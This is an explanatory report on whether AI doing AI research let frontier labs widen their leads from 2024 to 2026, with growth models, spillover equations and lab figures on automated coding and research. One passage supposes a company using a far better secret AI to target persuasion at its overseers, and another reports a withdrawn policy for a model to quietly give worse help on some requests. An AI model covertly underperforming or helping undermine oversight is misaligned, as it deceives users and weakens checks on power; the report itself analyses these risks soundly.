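# Has AI-assisted research widened the gaps between AI labs? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

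## The claim that AI research done by AI widens a small lead

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Since about 2025, these companies have given their existing models a growing part of the work of building the next ones. Some forecasters, and some of the labs, expect this to cause lead amplification. A lab that is slightly ahead has slightly better AI models to do its research, so it improves its models faster than its rivals do and its lead grows. The alternative is shared acceleration, in which AI tools speed up all the leading labs by about the same factor at about the same time, and no lab pulls further ahead.

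### How a lab builds a model, and which parts AI now does

A model such as Claude or GPT is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Staff collect and filter an enormous amount of text and other data, then run a training procedure on thousands of specialised chips. The procedure adjusts the parameters until the network predicts the data well. In a second stage, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and learns from the attempts that succeed. A large training run can take three months or more, so researchers first test their ideas on small models. Both the tests and the final run use compute, meaning chip capacity.

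Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the human work of building AI into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). AI has moved into engineering first, mainly through coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which can suggest a few lines for a programmer to copy, a coding agent can take a bug report, find the fault, change the files, run the tests and try again when they fail.

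The best outside account of how labs use such systems is *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. One machine-learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier lab had used internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. These are anecdotes about favourable tasks, but the workshop's private conversations convinced Toner and colleagues that the labs' heavy use of AI was real and not marketing.

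AI-assisted research can widen a small lead if better models speed up research more. Anthropic gives each model it releases the code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world training speedups, since they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, but they are still useful for comparing models. Two rival labs whose models are a few months apart would differ by less than these two models do, and how much a small lead widens depends on the size of that difference.

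### The claim, step by step

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, puts the mechanism into a few sentences. Taken apart, they run like this:

1. A developer with more chips can try more ideas: "more compute enables labs to run more experiments", and experiments are how labs discover algorithmic improvements, meaning ways to get a better model out of the same computation.
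2. AI takes over part of that research. As "frontier models increasingly conduct AI R&D themselves", the loop from compute to discovery "will tighten further".
3. The models then "help build their own successors".
4. An advantage in chips thus grows into an advantage in algorithms, and the end result is "a durable lead in AI itself".

Anthropic wrote this about countries, not about rival American labs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, applies the passage to rival companies and describes its starting point as an "early advantage". The original starting point is narrower, an advantage in chips. The difference matters for any test of the claim, because if a lab with more data centres pulls ahead, the data centres may explain most of its lead and research done by AI rather little.

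Anthropic has also made a version of this argument about its own business. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, transcribed the video that the company showed to investors in November 2026 before its stock-market listing. The video centres on "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a lab train the same model with less computation. With a 4x multiplier, 25 units of compute do the work of 100. Multipliers compound, so two 4x multipliers give 16x. Anthropic calls them a competitive advantage "that's hard to replicate" and expects Claude eventually to find them by itself, at an increasing rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus by the blogger thezvi, interprets "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, as the core of the business plan, and says the prospectus gives losing to rivals as the consequence of failing at it. A company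 selling shares has an incentive to describe its advantages as lasting, so these documents reliably show what Anthropic tells investors but are weak evidence that the mechanism works.

In a stronger version of the claim, the size of the lead hardly matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, without endorsing it, as part of what it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI can do most or all of AI research, human experts no longer limit the pace, and AI may overcome even shortages of chips or energy by designing better hardware. Progress then depends only on how good the best available AI is at research. Any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", and ever faster, so whoever reaches this point with even a small lead becomes impossible to catch.

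The proponents whom Amadori and colleagues quote are mostly more guarded than that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, thought it "plausible" that a lead of mere months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. An Anthropic pitch deck reported by TechCrunch made the stronger claim that the companies that train the best models of 2025/26 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist, so this is one of the few versions of the claim specific enough to test.

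The strong version also needs more than the leader's acceleration to show that the gap grows, because the followers have AI researchers too and also speed up. Whether the gap grows depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up research, which a simple growth model can make precise.

### Why several labs might stay close together

The opposing view combines arguments about bottlenecks, spillovers and shared tools, though no single document sets it out. Some of the best support for it comes from Anthropic's own publications.

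The standard argument about bottlenecks is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process left at their old speed limit how much speeding up the rest can help. Suppose coding agents can do half of the work of building a model, and humans must do the other half at the old speed. Agents that do their half 10 times faster make the whole process about 1.8 times faster, and agents that are 100 times faster make it just under 2 times faster. A lab with the 100-times-faster agents would therefore be about 9 per cent faster overall than a rival with the 10-times-faster ones. These figures are illustrative, but such bottlenecks are already visible. Anthropic reports that human review of code became one once agents began to produce so much of it.

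*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers four such frictions. The paper, whose co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, leans towards the view that AI-driven research could overcome them, but calls its evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

Only some of the frictions favour the labs that are behind. Diminishing returns probably do, because the leader is the first to run out of easy improvements, though Chan and colleagues think, on limited data, that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome this. Slow processes also help followers, since a leader can't benefit from a new pretraining idea until the training run ends, and a three-month run gives others time to catch up. Tasks that AI cannot do would hold everyone back, but nobody has good data on which tasks those are.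 The effect of scarce compute and data is harder to classify. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, a software-driven explosion looks impossible on the limited evidence available. Yet Toner and colleagues expect that if research is highly automated, the companies with the most chips would have the advantage. A compute bottleneck could therefore slow the whole field and also widen the gaps between labs.

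Spillovers are the ways one lab's advance helps its rivals, including publication, hiring, imitation and training on its outputs, which is known as distillation. Anthropic attributes Chinese labs' closeness to American ones partly to distillation and partly to their use of American models as research tools, along with smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. It thinks the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if governments shut these channels. So on Anthropic's account, a lead has to be defended to last. Export controls don't protect one American lab's lead over another.

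The labs also sell their models, so competitors' engineers can use the leader's coding agents. The leader partly controls how much this narrows the gap. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would quietly give worse help with requests aimed at building frontier language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison records that the company withdrew the policy after an outcry among researchers. He also quotes Jeremy Howard, a critic of the policy, who argued that a lab serious about slowing things down would bar itself from using its top model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Even without such limits, competitors get access late because labs often use a new model internally before they release it, and the leader's head start lasts at least that long.

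### What the experts could not settle

The participants in the CSET workshop came from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society, and those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, the other slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues found people talking past each other because they had different pictures of research in mind, and they separate four:

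| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | A productivity boost of perhaps 20 per cent grows to 10x, 100x and 1,000x as each improvement speeds up the next |
| Fizzle | Automation keeps rising, but the results are too meagre to feed further gains, and capability levels off |
| Amdahl's law | Some activities resist automation and set the overall pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very rapid, but it keeps demanding new kinds of work that only people can do |

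The claim that a small lead would grow fits best with an intelligence explosion. If progress fizzles instead, the leader reaches the plateau first and the others catch up. If people remain the limiting factor, a lab's advantage depends on its staff, whom a competitor can hire.

The workshop reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will bring one soon. Each camp can explain away apparent bad news. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could see a sign of limited intelligence, while optimists could blame a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed. That dispute is about the speed of the whole field, but release dates and test scores bear directly on the narrower question of how far apart the labs are.

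### One lab or several

Much of the concern about a runaway leader is about power. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none is far better than the rest at making and carrying out plans. A company with secret access to a far better system could, for example, use it to target persuasion at the people meant to restrain the company. The spread of the technology would help preserve those checks.

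A close race is also dangerous. Anthropic warns that close competition between American and Chinese labs would push companies to release models sooner and with less safety work, and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. The same pressure presumably exists between labs in San Francisco. Lead amplification would make it worse, because a lab that paused for three months would lose both that time and the compounding gains from it. Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab alone would mostly change which lab leads.

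### Two yardsticks, and why the test starts in 2024

Single benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores, are poorly suited to comparing labs over several years because models quickly reach the ceiling. On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, scores rose from low single digits to the ceiling in two years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The score has no natural unit, so it is useful only when compared with another model's.

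A time horizon does have a unit, which is the working time of a skilled person. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, usually uses a rate of 50 per cent. Anthropic cites a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The model itself may need far less time.

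Before 2024 there was almost nothing to test with either yardstick. At first, people at Anthropic wrote their own code, and early chatbots supplied only snippets. The amount of code each engineer merged stayed flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, and climbed faster in 2026. Willison dates the real take-off at OpenAI to 2026 too. The year 2024 is therefore a baseline, the last year in which the labs competed almost entirely through human research. The first years in which differences between the labs' AI systems as researchers could have affected the gaps are 2025 and 2026.

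The evidence from 2024 to 2026 can be used to test only the milder form of the claim. The strong form applies only past a threshold that no lab says it has crossed. People still choose the research directions, and in September 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. An improvement that an agent finds must also go through training, testing and release before it affects a public score, so part of what the agents of mid-2026 contributed will appear only in later models.

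## What the claim predicts for gaps and release dates

An example with two imaginary labs, scored on the same capability index, can show what lead amplification predicts. Both labs gain 15 points a year, and the follower is 5 points behind the leader. That pace is close to the real one. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A 5-point gap is small but noticeable. According to the conversion in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with an ECI score of 145 should get about 48 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and a model with 150 should get about 72 per cent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same 5 points raise the expected score by less, from 49 to 59 per cent.

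The follower's gap in points is the difference between the labs' scores on one date, here 5. Its lag in months is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. At 15 points a year, the leader gains 5 points in four months, so the lag is four months. Either figure works while both labs' speeds stay constant, but once a lab speeds up, the gap and the lag can move in different directions.

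### One year, four ways of speeding up

Suppose AI tools change the labs' speeds on the first day of a year. The table compares the labs' positions at the end of that year under four such changes and under no change. The figures are calculated from the assumed speeds and do not describe any real lab.

| What happens on the first day | Leader gains | Follower gains | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
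|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points | 15 points | 5 points | 4 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 30 points | 15 points | 20 points | 8 months |
| Both labs double their speed at once | 30 points | 30 points | 5 points | 2 months |
| The leader doubles its speed, and the follower does so on reaching the same score | 30 points | 25 points | 10 points | 4 months |
| Only the leader speeds up, by 1.2 times | 18 points | 15 points | 8 points | 5.3 months |

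The lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's present score. If only the leader doubles its speed, to 30 points a year, the follower gains 15 points over the year. The leader started 5 points ahead, so it needed 10 points to reach the same score, which took four months. The lag at the end of the year is therefore eight months.

If both labs double their speed at the same time, the gap stays at 5 points. The lag halves, because the leader now covers 5 points in two months instead of four, but the follower has not gained on the leader.

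The fourth row is closest to the mechanism that proponents describe, because a lab's speed there depends on how good its own AI is. The leader has the better AI, so it doubles its speed first. For four months it is twice as fast as the follower, and the gap widens from 5 points to 10. Then the follower's AI reaches the score at which the leader doubled its speed, and the follower doubles its speed too. The follower is four months behind at the end of the year, as it was at the start.

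### A growing gap with a constant lag

The lag stays constant under any rule that makes a lab's speed depend only on its own capability, as long as both labs follow the same rule. Let C be a lab's score and v(C) its speed at that score. A small step dC takes time dC / v(C), and the time from one score to another is the sum of these times. Since v is the same for both labs, the follower takes as long as the leader did between any two scores, and it reaches every score four months after the leader.

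The gap in points is the ground that the leader has covered during those four months:

gap in points = lag × the leader's average speed over the lag

If progress became 10 times faster, at 150 points a year, a four-month lag would be worth 50 points instead of 5.

So a constant lag should not reassure anyone worried about power. The checks on power that concern Chan and colleagues depend on how much better the leader's systems are, and 50 points is more than three years of progress at the old pace. But a widening gap in points doesn't prove amplification, because the gap between two labs that are equally good at turning AI into research will also widen as soon as the field accelerates.

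The same ambiguity affects a more elaborate model of two competing economic blocs in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. In this model, the technology gap changes because of a temporary head start, what the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and a term proportional to the gap. A positive value of this last term, on its own, makes the gap grow exponentially, and Sytsma interprets it as an intelligence explosion. But two blocs following identical rules, with each one's speed of progress rising in proportion to its capability, would produce the same equation, and the time lag between them would never change.

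The lag also depends less on how the index is built. Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A different scale could keep every model in the same order but stretch the upper end, making a steady gap in points look like a growing one. The leader would still have reached a given capability on the same date. Both measures reduce a model's capabilities to a single number, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, accepts that no such number really captures what a model can do. For example, a follower may be level with the leader in coding but half a year behind in mathematics.

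### What could make the lag grow

The lag grows only if the follower advances more slowly than the leader did at the same score. Something other than its AI's general capability must then be slowing the follower down.

Some possible causes fit the claim well. The leader may have trained its models specifically for AI research, so that they help more than other models with the same index score. It may use an internal model much better than any it has released. Or it may have reorganised its work so that agents spend less time waiting for people. In each case, the leader gets more research out of AI than the follower will when it reaches the same public score.

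Chips are a likely cause, though a less interesting one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries deciding whether to pause AI development. In the model, AI of a given capability is equally useful for research in both countries, but at the same capability and on the same date, the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace because the follower can put far less computing power into it. This figure comes from an illustrative scenario and is not an estimate for any real country or lab.

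Customers can have a similar effect. In Sytsma's model, wider use of a lab's AI provides data that improve the technology, better technology attracts more use, and income from that use pays for more hardware. These loops can widen the gap even when technology spreads to the follower and no AI does AI research.

Time, on the other hand, can help the follower. If every lab's computing power grows from year to year, the follower reaches a given score with more chips than the leader had at that point. Gan calculates that if the leader stops, a follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing will therefore catch up in 4.4 months rather than six. A boost that depends on the date, such as growing compute or a new tool on sale to everyone, shortens the lag in the same way as when both labs double at once.

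### How spillovers shrink the lag

So far, the follower has learned nothing from the leader. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the opposite extreme: if many labs can easily replicate a breakthrough in software, another lab catches up shortly after it. Gan puts this into an equation by assuming that spillovers close a fixed share of the gap each month. With v for the leader's speed, a for the speed of the follower's own research and d for the monthly share:

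monthly change in the gap = v − a − d × gap

The gap stops changing when it reaches (v − a) / d.

Suppose spillovers close the gap between the two imaginary labs at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a month, close to the 10.6 per cent in Gan's scenario. Each lab's own research still adds 15 points a year before any speed-up. If neither lab speeds up, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.5 within a year, and the lag from four months to 1.2. If only the leader doubles its speed, the gap after a year is 10.2 points and the lag is 4.1 months, compared with 20 points and eight months without spillovers. The lag then levels off at five months, whereas without spillovers it would keep growing by six months a year.

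A gap of 10.2 points and a lag of 4.1 months are almost exactly what two equal labs would show if each doubled its pace of progress on reaching the same score. An outsider with only the scores could not tell whether the leader had a real advantage that leaked to its rival or no advantage.

Spillovers of this kind also limit the lag. Once the gap has settled, the lag is (1 − a/v) / d, which cannot exceed 1/d. If d is 10 per cent a month, the follower ends up at most 10 months behind, however fast the leader becomes. But d is a guess, so the limit is uncertain too. Gan fitted the 10.6 per cent to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Sytsma illustrates the spread of technology between economic blocs with a gap that halves in about five years, or roughly 1 per cent a month, which would put the limit at seven years. Actual spillovers between labs, including those that help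 open-weight and Chinese developers, could be inside or outside this range.

Parker Whitfill, who has co-authored papers on the economics of AI research, argued in an online post that access to the leader's models could let a follower overtake the leader. If OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7 and GPT-7 trains GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for the steps in between. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could withhold its best models.

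How much the follower gains depends on how long the leader waits before release. Suppose a new model doubles the leader's speed, and the leader releases it after two months of internal use. The follower can then buy access, so its speed doubles after two months instead of four. It ends the year 7.5 points and three months behind. If the leader released the model immediately, the lag would fall to two months. If it waited four months or more, the lag would stay at four months, because the follower would by then have an equally good model of its own.

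Because of spillovers, the lag also differs from the length of time a leader could safely stop work. Gan's follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts. Spillovers account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, and they fade as it gets closer.

### A field that accelerates as a whole

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) examines when improvements in AI research begin to amplify themselves. This depends on a ratio that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The numerator is how much a small gain in research capability raises later research productivity, after losses in evaluation, training and deployment. The denominator is how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the ratio is above 1, the effects of each gain grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade.

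With several labs, each lab has one ratio for its effect on itself and one for its effect on each other lab. Burtsev arranges these ratios in a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the ratio for the whole field. The field's ratio can exceed 1 even when every lab's own ratio is below 1, so shared improvements can make a field self-amplifying even if no single lab is.

Suppose two equal labs each have an own ratio of 0.8 and an effect of 0.3 on the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined ratio is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so both speed up. The difference between them follows a ratio of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so an extra gain at one lab soon spreads to the other and the labs draw level. The numbers are invented and the example leaves out delays, but by Burtsev's own equations, an explosion in the field can occur while the gap between labs shrinks.

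Burtsev also simulates larger networks, again with illustrative numbers. In one, three closed labs exchange little, and their capabilities gradually diverge. The leading lab has an own ratio of exactly 1, and the other two have ratios below 1. In another, three actors with own ratios below 1 share improvements freely. They put in 20 per cent less research effort than the closed labs but get from the model's threshold for artificial general intelligence to its threshold for superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed labs.

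Burtsev warns that fast progress is not by itself a sign of self-amplification. More money or chips can speed up a field without changing the ratio, and a field whose ratio has just passed 1 may look as if it is only getting a little faster. Growth in the ECI has already sped up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have raised the top score by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without this ability. The first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, before the labs handed much of their coding to agents.

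### How much the data can hide

An early advantage from AI research could be much smaller than a doubling of speed. A leader that becomes 1.2 times as fast, while the follower's speed stays the same, gains only 3 extra points and 1.3 extra months in a year.

Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, a leading model of June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That margin of about 3 points is as large as the whole predicted effect. Measuring a change in the gap also takes four scores, for two labs at two dates. If each score had an independent margin of 3 points, the margin on the change would be about 6. The actual margin may be smaller, because Epoch AI scores all models relative to the same two fixed models, so part of the error probably shifts rivals' scores together. Even so, the leader would have to keep its advantage for about two years, adding 6 points and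 3.3 months to the gap, before the change began to show.

Irregular releases add to the problem. Between December 2024 and June 2026, new records on the ECI came between 16 and 104 days apart. A follower that progresses steadily, four months behind the leader, but releases a model only every four months would have a measured lag of four months on release day. By the day before its next release, the lag would be almost eight months, because its best public model would be almost four months old. Swings this large hide an effect of 1.3 months. Measuring only on the follower's release days, and counting back to the leader's first model with at least the same score, helps.

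### Counting releases is a weaker test

If AI speeds up research, labs might release models more often. But the number of releases doesn't measure how much each one improves on the last. A lab that gains 15 points a year can make the same progress in three releases of 5 points each or six of 2.5.

Faster research doesn't necessarily lead to more frequent releases either. If long training runs determine when a lab can release models, it would release better models at the same intervals. Another lab might repeatedly improve one model after its main training run and release every version. Both lead amplification and shared acceleration would allow the leader to release more often, so the leader's release dates alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

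Secrecy also makes release dates a less reliable guide to the gap between labs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI firms, assumes that rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before a rival responds. A leader could therefore be increasing its lead while releasing little. Secrecy distorts the lag too. If a lab is six months ahead but holds every model back three months longer than its rival does, it appears to be only three months ahead. Still, the lag at least compares models of equal capability.

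### What would count as evidence

The most direct comparison is how long each lab takes to move between the same two scores on the index, such as 150 and 155. The lag is growing if the follower takes longer than the leader did, and shrinking if it takes less time. The pattern has to hold over several releases, because one delayed model can produce either result.

| Conclusion | Observations that would support it |
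|---|---|
| Lead amplification | The lag grows over several releases and the same lab stays ahead. The growth begins after that lab hands much of its research to AI, and is too large for differences in chips, spending or customers to explain. |
| Shared acceleration | The leading labs speed up at about the same date. The gap in points stays roughly constant while the lag shrinks. |
| Neither on its own | The whole field moves fast, or labs release more often. The gap in points widens while the lag stays the same. One release opens a lead that the next one closes. |

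A lag that stayed constant for two years would be stronger evidence against a large speedup than against a small one. If the leader alone had doubled its speed and nothing had leaked to its rivals, its lead would have grown by 10 months, which would be visible even in these imprecise measurements. A leader that was 1.2 times as fast could easily go undetected, especially if its rivals learned from it.

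## How much of the labs' work AI does

AI can widen a lab's lead only once it does a significant part of the lab's research, so a fair test of whether it has done so requires knowing when each lab reached that point. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from the labs themselves, and the best-known measure is the share of their code that AI writes.

Google announced its own figures, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites its parent company, Alphabet, for the middle one. Anthropic published the first two of its figures in June 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the third from Anthropic's November announcement of new models. The OpenAI figure, from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, is for growth rather than a share.

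| Date | Lab | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Lines merged into the company's codebase and traced to Claude |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code that AI generated |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code that AI generated |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged lines traced to Claude |
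| August 2026 | OpenAI | Several times the level before 2025 | Code per active contributor, including code that people wrote |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Merged code that Claude wrote |

It is harder to tell how much of Meta's and xAI's work AI does. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a ranking from early that year, the forecaster FutureSearch found no evidence that AI had sped up xAI's research, and asked whether Meta's employees even used Meta's models for coding.

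The Google and Anthropic percentages aren't comparable. A programmer may reject a line that an AI tool suggests, and an accepted line may be removed before colleagues approve the change and merge it into the shared codebase. The same month of work can therefore produce three different percentages, depending on whether a company counts suggested, accepted or merged lines. Google's "new code" also includes code for its search engine, video site and phone operating system, and its AI researchers write only a small part of the total.

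Even within Anthropic, estimates depend on which code is counted. When the company put Claude's share of merged lines at just over 80 per cent, its leaders were publicly estimating 90 per cent or more because they included scripts and experimental code. The merged figure is more conservative, since it misses some of Claude's lines and counts auto-generated files as if people had written them. But it also leaves out the throwaway code that researchers write to try an idea, which is probably the code closest to research.

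### Why a code share is not a speed-up

Suppose an experiment takes a researcher ten working days, with 2.5 spent writing the code and 7.5 choosing the experiment, waiting for the training run and interpreting the results. If a coding agent writes 90 per cent of the lines, the researcher spends a quarter of a day writing the rest and another quarter checking the agent's work. The experiment then takes eight days, so the researcher is 1.25 times as fast. If the agent wrote every line and nobody had to check the code, the experiment would still take 7.5 days.

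The share of code written by AI can rise without saving any time. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI has written 90 per cent of the code, but the engineer's own work takes as long as before. Something like this happened at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, so at most an eighth of that code can have replaced what the engineer used to produce, and the rest was additional. Some of the additional code was valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

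People disagree about how much a real gain in staff productivity speeds up progress in the models. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported about 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and developers' estimates of this kind have proved too high before. It also estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about 5 times as fast. It also suggests that a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project would put the threshold at around 8 times. By Redwood's estimate, a true fourfold gain would bring a lab close to twice its old pace, whereas by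 Anthropic's it would make little difference.

### What it means that Claude "leads" 26 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its AI research and development AI performs, using a scale that Epoch AI devised. The scale has six automation levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the upper three:

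- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then builds, tests and deploys the solution by itself.

In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

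"Leads" is a strong word for AL4, because a person still sets the task, corrects the model as it works and approves what it produces. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate the change, because the index depends on a threshold. Once Claude was doing large parts of most tasks, a moderate improvement that let people supervise a little less closely could have moved a lot of work from AL3 to AL4 in a few months.

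Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the labs have no standard method for such measurements and that letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. It plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessors. In the outside check made so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

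Pistillo and colleagues also point out that a company-wide average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. That would be the most interesting case for lead amplification, because such a project could keep improving without waiting much for people, even if the other three-quarters of the company still worked under close direction.

### Fixed goals and open choices

Claude's most impressive results at Anthropic come from tasks where success is measured by a score. In the company's training-code test, where Mythos Preview reached its 52-fold speed-up, the goal and the measure of success are fixed. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A lot of AI research works this way, but someone first has to decide which code is worth speeding up.

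Anthropic also tested that sort of judgement. It picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also told how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64 per cent.

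In these cases, however, the person had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time. So Mythos Preview was far better than a skilled person at making a given program run fast, but usually worse at deciding what to do next than Anthropic's researchers were when they chose well. If progress depends mostly on those strong choices, a lab with a much better coding agent may not get much further ahead. Anthropic responds that breakthroughs are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling things up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

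### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its median researcher made only modest use of AI agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Until June, all the agents in the research organisation together ran for less time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

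OpenAI's November follow-up post, *Research acceleration*, puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day in October. By then, there were 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday. The technology site iXBT's Russian article about the post, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the earlier ratio as 0.5, which makes the increase about elevenfold.

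An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so 5.7 agent workdays per researcher are not equivalent to 5.7 extra researchers. How much an agent gets done in that time depends on the task. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, but they took 800 hours in total, or 100 agent workdays, compared with roughly ten human workdays. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The project therefore doesn't provide a fixed rate for converting agent workdays into human ones.

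Free Press Journal reports a still larger rise, 124-fold since December, in the "output" of OpenAI's typical research employee. The figure appears in a passage about usage, so "output" almost certainly means the text that agents generated.

In a survey reported in the November post, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If a team of 60 people with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. This is a rough conversion of a hypothetical answer, and it assumes that a team's output rises in proportion to its size, but the estimate is much closer to the result of the ten-day experiment above than to 5.7 or 124.

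### Did the agents get better at real research tasks?

Researchers may use agents more without the agents succeeding more often. OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. The September post reported that success rates "generally increased" between January and July. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), judged that they had stayed flat. If Naam was right, agents improved little on the tasks that matter most for lead amplification, even though models improved quickly on public tests in the same half-year.

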